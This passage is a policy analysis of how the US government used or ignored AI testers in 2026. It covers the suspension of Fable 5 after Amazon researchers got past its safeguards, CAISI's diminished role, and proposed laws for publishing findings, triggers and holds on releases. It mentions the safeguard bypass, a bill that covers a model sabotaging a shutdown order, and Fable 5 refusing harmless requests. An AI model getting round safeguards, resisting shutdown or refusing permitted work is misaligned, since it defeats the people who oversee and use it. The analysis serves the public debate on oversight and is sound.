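The government gave the shorter explanation, citing national security in its directive. In a letter to Anthropic on 26 June, quoted in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. The letter explains why the government began to relent, but not how dangerous it had thought the model was.

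Anthropic disputed that the Amazon report showed any special danger. It said it had repeated the work with other models and found that many weaker ones, including some from its competitors, could identify the same software flaws. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration. In the company's view, Amazon had bypassed only the outer layer of the safeguards. Fable 5 refuses many harmless requests as a precaution, and getting past such a refusal gives an attacker little.

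If this is right, the suspension protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so other researchers could try to repeat the comparison.

The government could reply that the particular flaws mattered less than what the bypass suggested about the safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If researchers at one company got past the outer layer within days, someone more determined might get further. A politician in a meeting could only guess how likely that was, but a testing center could attack the safeguards for a week or two and report how far it got.

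No agreed standard told officials what to do with such a report. Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no common measure for deciding when a bypass calls for action, and began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
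- how easily other people could find it

A shared scale would make a tester's finding easier to act on, since officials could agree in advance that a high score means a delay. Who writes the scale would also matter. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion, and a company that helps choose the criteria can choose ones that suit its products.

### What the center's tests contributed to the restoration

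During the suspension, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, an automated system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on this, and that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The company accepted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

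According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the best evidence that the center contributed to the restoration. An official who wanted to lift the controls needed some assurance that the problem was under control, and assurance from government testers was more credible than assurance from the company.

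Anthropic wrote that sentence, though, and CAISI has published no report to compare it with. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the testers tried, what they counted as a success or whether they expressed reservations. "Extraordinarily strong" might be a fair summary of a long report or only its most favorable line.

The dates of the tests matter too, but Anthropic doesn't give them. Its sentence is therefore compatible with the government having ignored CAISI and with CAISI having helped to change the government's mind. If CAISI tested the original safeguards before 12 June, when it apparently had the model, and already considered them very strong, the government suspended Fable 5 against the findings of its own experts or without asking for them. If CAISI tested them only afterwards, its result would have suggested that the order had been unnecessary and might have hastened the end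 of the suspension.

There were other reasons to restore the model. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned to some American organisations four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended. That order is hard to explain by test results for Fable 5's safeguards alone, and suggests that officials were also weighing who would use the models and how much they trusted Anthropic.

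The new classifier was the only condition of release that clearly changed, and it addressed a weakness that Amazon had found. By the definition used here, the government's response to Amazon is the clearest sign in this episode that it heeded advice, if a company's research report counts as advice. Amazon's researchers had no official role and no reported agreement with CAISI, but they had a specific, alarming result that reached people who could act on it at once.

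### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government intervened more mildly with OpenAI's next models. It delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI was only "peripherally involved", according to Transformer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government required a preview of the three models' capabilities before their wider release in July.

Neither source identifies a test result that caused the delay or a condition that OpenAI had to meet. The government may have found no problems and only needed time to check, or it may have asked for changes in private. If CAISI ran the tests that reassured officials, it influenced the release date even if it found no danger, but the public evidence doesn't show that CAISI ran those tests.

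It is also unclear what made the preview mandatory, since the executive order Trump signed on 2 June asked only for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI may have needed little persuasion, because the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market three days after its release, and a company that refused a request for early access could expect the same. The threat of suspension may have given government testers better access than any of their agreements did. But the power to suspend a model belonged to the officials who control exports, and they could use it without consulting CAISI.

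### The director, the order and the halt to publication

The center's position was unstable throughout these decisions. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer, citing unnamed officials, attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, after it refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

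Fall replaced him and lasted about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his resignation to Reuters, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 21 July. The head of NIST then became acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November. A director who may leave within months has little time to earn a senior official's trust, and the next director had seen how quickly the White House could remove one.

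Officials also limited what the center could say in public. Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the June order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The same sources said that White House officials had told the center in May to remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

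The White House did not deny this in its published reply. A spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. A national security memorandum that the White House published that month supports the impression that the center had lost standing. Its section on AI threats named security officials but left out CAISI.

One exception to the halt was CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, which examines a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was half a year older. NIST (2026) put the result on its website on 17 July. There is no sign of a similar public assessment of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. An administration can easily publish a report on a foreign competitor's weaknesses, but a report on an American model could embarrass a company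 it supports or show that officials had ignored a warning.

A more respectable reason for the difference is that a public report on a new American model might help attackers find its weak points before the company has repaired them. Secrecy would have offered less protection with GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. But a government could address this concern by publishing the main conclusion and withholding the technical details for a few weeks.

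The dispute also divided the administration. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI told officials that the center should keep its powers, and publicly asked for it to get more resources. The company's executives praised the center's technical skill. They may also have preferred it because, unlike security officials, it couldn't delay their releases. Analysts told the newspaper that companies might change their release plans if they feared such delays.

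### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The June order was meant to replace these improvised decisions with a procedure. It asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework for these reviews was complete, though the official who confirmed it gave no details of its contents.

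Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said the companies had not seen the details either on the morning of the next day's White House briefing. The companies expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If it does, CAISI may have shaped it through its earlier work, even if nobody asked for the center's opinion in August. Transformer had reported in July that the center would play a "crucial" part in the new standards, again without a document showing what that part was.

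CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework by 10 September, and no known provision required the government to release the results of a review. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, so the government had an opportunity to examine the model. His statement doesn't show who examined it, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything before the release.

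Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary from August, argues that the framework's secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. Outsiders do not know which companies the framework covers, who the evaluators are or what criteria they use. People can suspect favouritism when a model passes and a political grudge when one fails. The commentary accepts that some details could help attackers but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

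This objection is strong about public trust but weaker about influence, because officials can find a secret report as persuasive as a published one, and perhaps more so if the testers can write more frankly. But secrecy also lets officials ignore a warning without political consequences.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its duties changed much less. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still refers to voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gives the center no power to approve or delay a model. It also instructs the center to guard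 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the center has to promote the industry it tests.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force answers directly to Trump and Wiles. None of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center.

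Eight days later, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters, which summarised the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions.

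The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials told it that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing the October plan or a substitute for it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, and no published order sets out who now directs the center's work. Both accounts depend on anonymous sources, but they come from different news organisations and agree on the direction of the change.

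In mid-November, NIST listed a new CAISSI publication on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents while training and testing their models. This qualifies the Associated Press's statement that the center had stopped publishing its research, but the publication is general guidance and contains no information about any particular model. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on individual systems had stopped.

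New York has started its own testing program. On 10 November, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that independent researchers at a center at Binghamton University would examine advanced AI systems and give officials evidence for their decisions, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. More than 80 scientists are to contribute. They can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they can't test models before release as CAISSI does, but the White House has no say over what they publish.

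### Sidelined, or closer to the decision?

On one reading, the administration has sidelined its experts. It removed a director within days, stopped the center's reports on American models and made two major decisions with little apparent use of the center's tests. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials close to the president will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. The September agreement, in which leading companies promised Trump they would police themselves with help from outside auditors, also makes the purpose of the government's own tests less clear.

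Others told the agency that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 case offers some support for this view. CAISI had the model and the expertise in June, but the discussion took place in the White House, and CAISI's director joined late. Three officials who work in the White House could raise a test result before the others had made up their minds. AISI seems to benefit from a similar link, since one of its senior staff advises the prime minister.

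Closeness to the White House may not be enough to give the center influence. According to a senior Commerce official cited by Reuters, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to run the center jointly with him. If they accepted, the White House was already close to the center in the spring, yet the tests still counted for little in June. However, the official had an interest in presenting the Commerce Department as cooperative, and the invitation may not have led to a working arrangement.

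Cairncross's role fits either view. He reportedly stopped the center's reports, which would fit a wish to control its findings. But he also pushed for security to count for more in model reviews, so he may want those findings for his own use. Closer supervision may increase the White House's trust in the testers while reducing outsiders' trust, as Crawford and Sobel's model and Cash and colleagues' criteria suggest.

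The two readings predict different things about the next decision on a model:

| Evidence | If the experts have lost influence | If closeness has given them more |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the decision | The same before and after the test results arrive | They change when the results arrive |
| The three officials' part in meetings | They explain or defend what others have decided | They present findings while the outcome is open |
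| A result that the White House dislikes | It stays in a file, or someone softens it | It delays, restricts or frees a model anyway |
| Conditions placed on a release | They match concerns raised by companies or other agencies | They match a detail that only CAISSI had found |

The third row would be the most informative, because agreement with welcome advice is weak evidence of influence. A serious warning about a model from a company the administration favoured would test the arrangement, as would a reassuring result about an Anthropic model while the administration was in dispute with Anthropic.

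Some of the evidence about CAISI's influence in June should already exist. CAISI's test records would show whether it had judged Fable 5's original safeguards before the directive, and the Commerce Department's emails would show whether anyone who drafted the directive had read that judgement. Congress could ask for both without revealing how the bypass worked. Anthropic and OpenAI also know what CAISI told them and what they changed as a result.

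Both readings could also turn out to be partly true. Three experts working in the White House might persuade officials more often than they did from NIST, while the center they left loses its most senior people and publishes nothing the public could use to judge a release. Their influence would then depend on a few personal relationships and could end as abruptly as Burns's appointment did.

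## What would make governments heed an AI evaluation body?

A government would find it hardest to ignore an evaluation body that could publish specific recommendations if a named official had to respond to them within days and had the legal power to delay a model's release. Having a budget and being established in law would help the body survive a hostile government, but would not oblige anyone to consider its advice. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from other fields, because the proposals for AI are recent and largely untried.

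Deadlines and secure appointments can help an evaluation body persuade a minister to heed its warning, but a minister with no power over a model's release can only ask the company to wait.

### A right to publish

A right to publish lets testers decide when a finding becomes public. It would prevent White House officials from stopping a testing center's reports, as they reportedly did with CAISI's in June 2026. The right matters mostly for findings that embarrass someone, since governments and companies are usually happy to publish good news themselves.

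*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal law. OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would then have to publish the findings and its response. This would make a warning public even if the White House disliked it, but the developer would write the account. Khan sees a similar problem in the blueprint's transparency reports, where a developer could leave out almost anything by classing it as a security matter or a trade secret. She suggests that developers file a complete copy with a regulator and that an adjudicator settle disputes over the omissions.

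Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body of five to seven members that would publish its own judgements on whether laboratories, investors and governments have given checkable answers about who can stop a system. It would not test models. The organisation under review would see the judgement before publication, and the body would print the organisation's unedited reply beside it. A testing body could adopt the same procedure, which would take a few extra days.

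Testers can't take back a public warning. If the warning is wrong, the company may lose customers for nothing, and if access is voluntary, it may give the testers less time with its next model. The evidence that publicity sways officials is weak. In the largest study of the FDA's advisory committees, press coverage made no measurable difference to whether the agency followed their advice.

### Findings that could help attackers

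How long a finding stays dangerous to publish depends on what it reveals. Attackers may learn from a report on water networks which old software to look for, and they could exploit that software with a different model or without one.

Publishing how testers got past a model's safeguards does less immediate harm before release, when few outsiders can use the model, than soon after. This favours early publication, provided the company fixes the flaw before launch. The utilities' weaknesses need to stay confidential for longer, because their networks are already running and some of the flaws may take months to fix.

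Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a government may classify the content of a decision record, but never the record's existence. Anyone who withholds information would have to say why and for how long. In the water-utility case, the testers could announce on the first day that they had found a serious cyber risk and recommended a delay. They would give the attack method only to the company and the utilities, and set a date for publishing the rest. Journalists could then compare the recommendation with the decision without learning how the attack works. But attackers would learn even from this short notice that the model was worth trying on the day of its release.

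A minister who controls what stays secret can use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing warning. To guard against this, a committee of legislators with security clearance could read the full report and state publicly whether the secrecy was justified.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. Under the June 2026 executive order, US agencies use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a model before the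 public does. The tests could remain classified, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

A second group of experts would make it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as a mistake. It would also take extra time, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. Although the centers don't depend on AI companies for money, they depend on the government whose officials they would be checking. The proposal also doesn't require those officials to explain why they overruled an assessor.

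### A deadline for a reasoned reply

Requiring ministers to follow the body's advice or explain why not by a deadline would prevent them from staying silent until after an AI model's launch. The US transportation secretary has 90 days to answer NTSB recommendations, but a minister would need to respond to advice on an AI release within days.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record that would name anyone who overrode a warning. After a serious failure, reviewers would check whether that person had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

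Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Sweden's Lagrådet as a precedent for making it visible when a government overrides advice. The Lagrådet is a council of senior judges that gives a public opinion on proposed laws before parliament votes. The judges cannot stop a bill, but a government that ignores them has to do so openly. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as proof that the same arrangement would work for AI.

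Personal exposure can make officials too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons keeping their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A minister might ask for a delay after every warning, however weak. Another might write that the government had considered the report and found the company's safeguards adequate. That would meet the deadline without explaining the decision. The law could require the minister to identify the finding they dispute or the benefit that justifies the risk.

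### A place in law and a separate budget

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. In February 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to write the center into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A Senate committee approved a version in 2024, but despite support from both parties, the idea has not become law.

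The House proposal originally had a larger budget. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. They later split the draft into separate bills. The House Science Committee advanced the center's bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By then the proposed budget had fallen to $20 million. Transformer attributes the cut to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

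*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

Writing the center into law would mainly protect its existence. Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Stability could also help the center recruit. But a law could give testers duties without giving any to the officials who receive their results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported codification at the same hearing but wanted the center to focus on standards. A law with that focus could make the testers' jobs secure but leave them little part in decisions about releases.

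A separate budget protects testers only if nobody can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest funding the body that would judge laboratories' answers through a levy on participating laboratories and investors. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the money, and the body would have two years of funding before it published its first judgement. A testing center that relies on annual government funding doesn't need to please companies to keep its budget, but politicians can still cut it.

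Khan thinks that even with a budget of $100 million a year, a center's main constraints would be the pay of scarce experts and the cost of classified computing facilities. She also warns against giving a new institution too many unfamiliar tasks at once. A center that has to write standards, certify private assessors and invent new measurements could have too few people left to test models that are about to be released.

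### Appointments that survive an unwelcome report

Protected appointments, usually with fixed terms and limits on dismissal, let testers deliver bad news without risking their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body whose members would serve for three years and could be removed only by a majority of the other members. They would judge supervisors' independence partly by who can dismiss them and who pays their pension.

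The House Science Committee's June text for the House bill (2026) requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director with suitable experience within three months. This would make it harder to appoint someone who knew nothing about the subject, but it would not have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns after four days.

A companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an under secretary for AI security to write rules for developers and license the private organisations that check them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. The line leaves the appointment to the Commerce Secretary.

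Protecting advisers from dismissal makes it harder to remove one who is incompetent or exaggerates every danger. A newly elected government may also have good reasons to want different advisers. Staggered terms would let each government appoint some members without replacing all of them at once, but a minister may trust private warnings less when they come from an adviser someone else chose.

### Triggers agreed before a crisis

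A trigger links a particular finding to a particular action before anyone knows which company it will affect. This makes it harder for ministers to change the standard because they like the company or fear bad publicity.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends such triggers. It proposes giving AI safety and security institutes formal duties in a crisis, in addition to their advisory and monitoring work. Governments would prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and activate international contacts. Courts and strict transparency rules would limit these powers. The paper also recommends placing institute staff closer to political leaders and forming rapid-response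 teams with allied countries.

Three earlier crises support the case for preparation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when the WannaCry ransomware struck the health service in 2017, but its technical credibility allowed it to coordinate the response. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization lacked enforcement powers, and political disputes over expertise made cooperation harder. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments could build on existing institutions.

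In those cases, people could already see the damage. A test result before a launch is a prediction, so a mandate that begins with a crisis would start too late. To deal with the water-network finding, lawmakers would have to make the test result itself trigger the mandate.

That requires a threshold, and small tests make thresholds unreliable. Suppose the law holds back any model that breaks into the test network in at least 5 of 20 attempts (25%). If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 20% has a 37% chance of reaching five successes by luck, and a model with a true rate of 30% has a 24% chance of staying below five. With ten times as many attempts and a threshold of 50 successes, each of these errors falls to about 5%.

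Lawmakers also have to define the danger. Khan notes that the United States still lacks a settled definition of a reportable cyber incident under a law it passed in 2022. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is more specific. Its conditions for reporting an incident include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, economic damage of $100 million and the sabotage of a shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These examples don't cover a model that breaks into a copy of a water network because testers told it to.

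A rule written in advance still leaves room for judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the judgement moves to whoever defines the trigger, measures the result and verifies it.

### A power to hold a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that warning is not the same as control, which by their definition requires identifiable people who can intervene while the outcome can still change and who must answer for failing to do so. They propose a supervisor inside each laboratory who does not report to its chief executive. This person could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

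The arrangement could start with a contract, before any new law. Concerns would go to a senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. The authors also want a quick right of appeal and a record of decisions not to intervene. They admit that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive, so durable oversight would need legislation. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they disclose this interest.

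The FRONTIER Act would instead give the power to a politician, the Commerce Secretary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless a new finding justified renewal. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

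This design addresses the minister's lack of power over the company, but not the risk that the minister does nothing. The summary gives a deadline for the verifier but none for the Secretary, and it doesn't mention any duty to explain a refusal.

The standard for an order is also high. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. If the danger is that the model helps someone build a cyber weapon, it counts only if that help isn't publicly available elsewhere. A company could therefore argue, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that weaker models already on the market can do the same thing.

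The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could protect companies from improvised measures such as the suspension of Fable 5, although a government might claim to be acting on other grounds. The advocacy group ARI objects that developers would still be the first to decide whether to release a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it.

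Other proposals put the power elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Khan reports that Anthropic has proposed an aviation-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. OpenAI's blueprint would leave that decision with the company.

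Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January.

### The case against binding power

Voters cannot remove the experts who run an evaluation, and skill at testing doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk a country should accept. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having an expert refer the case and a cabinet member decide whether to issue an order, with a copy of any order going to Congress. An automatic hold would give the testers more power, because their result would stop the release before a politician had acted. But the legislature would have chosen the threshold, and it could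 let a minister lift the hold.

The uncertainty of the tests is a harder problem. In the earlier worked example, most warnings were false alarms, so a hold after every warning would mostly stop harmless models. That may be acceptable if the hold lasts four weeks and a new test can end it, but not if the ban is permanent. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure some dangers, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Lawmakers could start with results that a second team can reproduce, such as a break-in to a copied network.

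Binding tests would also slow releases, including models that help hospitals or network defenders. To limit delays, OpenAI would let a company release its model without penalty if the government missed a deadline. Khan objects that companies would then be most likely to avoid the requirement when testers were overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. A company that waits may fall behind rivals that face no such rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have contractual stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed.

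Companies could use their expertise to capture the body. The body needs testers who have worked at frontier laboratories, and many of them may want to return. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules, cooling-off periods and published methods, and says the public body should have the final say on its standards. She also questions the plan for a new industry of private assessors, because the government could itself test the models of about five frontier companies. Industry can also influence the rules before testing begins. CyberScoop reported that the final June executive order appeared to weaken provisions that companies had opposed in an earlier draft.

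Advisory bodies can be captured too, especially those that depend on companies for access. But capture does more damage when the body has formal authority, because a favourable result then looks like a government guarantee.

A company that now shares its models voluntarily might stop if a bad result could block a launch, but lawmakers can make access compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could demand unredacted records at any time, and developers that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Compelling access would be harder for Britain than for the United States, because an American company could respond by releasing its model in Britain later or not at all. Even in the United States, a law can more easily force a company to hand over records than make its engineers volunteer useful information that testers didn't think to request.

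### Ten days before a release: an illustration

This example is invented. On day 0, evaluators report that a model with its safeguards on broke into a copy of a water utility's network in 6 of 20 attempts. The company plans to release the model on day 10. The evaluators think four weeks would be enough to restrict the model's hacking functions and repair the most exposed utilities. In the first three arrangements below, the minister can request a delay but cannot order one. In the fourth, the law requires a delay for any model that succeeds in at least 5 of 20 attempts.

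| Arrangement | What the minister can do | What the company can do | What the press can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private points of attention | Call the company, alert the utilities, or do nothing and claim to have weighed the matter | Release on schedule, or change the model quietly | Report the warning only if someone leaks it |
| Published recommendation to delay for four weeks | Request the delay, reject the advice, or stay silent until the launch | Agree, dispute the test in public, or offer a restriction instead | Compare the advice with the decision and ask other experts about the test |
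| Comply or explain within five days | Request the delay by day 5, or publish reasons for refusing | Send counter-evidence before the deadline, and still reject a request | Check the minister's reasons while five days remain |
| Pre-agreed trigger that holds the release by default | Leave the hold in place, or lift it and publish the reasons | Repair the model and request a new test, ask for the hold to end, or go to court | Question a decision to lift the hold, or the cost of keeping it |

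The private route could work well with an attentive minister and a cooperative company. If the minister calls the company on day 1, its engineers have more than a week to restrict the hacking functions, and it doesn't have to admit a fault in public. But if the minister is busy, the model comes out unchanged and nobody outside learns of the warning.

Publishing a recommendation lets other people act on it without the minister. A utility manager who reads it can disconnect vulnerable equipment that afternoon. But the AI company will probably respond within hours that the evaluators tested an early version, and few journalists can judge that claim before the launch. The minister can wait for the argument to become confusing and then let the launch date pass without acting.

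Under comply or explain, the minister has to take a position by day 5. If the minister refuses to request a delay because the company has added a new safeguard, the evaluators have five days to test it and show whether it justifies the refusal. If the minister requests a delay, the company can still refuse and release the model on day 10.

With the trigger, the model stays off the market unless the government acts. A minister who wants to help the company has to lift the hold and defend that decision in public. The company can fairly object that six successes are only one more than the threshold, and ask for a test with 200 attempts. If the model succeeds in only 12 of them after repairs, the hold can end early. If the larger test takes three weeks and shows that the original model was also below the limit, hospitals and network defenders will have waited unnecessarily.

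The trigger also shifts the pressure to the evaluators. If an attempt got through the network's outer defences but failed to reach the pumps, the evaluators would have to decide whether to count it as a success, knowing that one more success could stop the launch.
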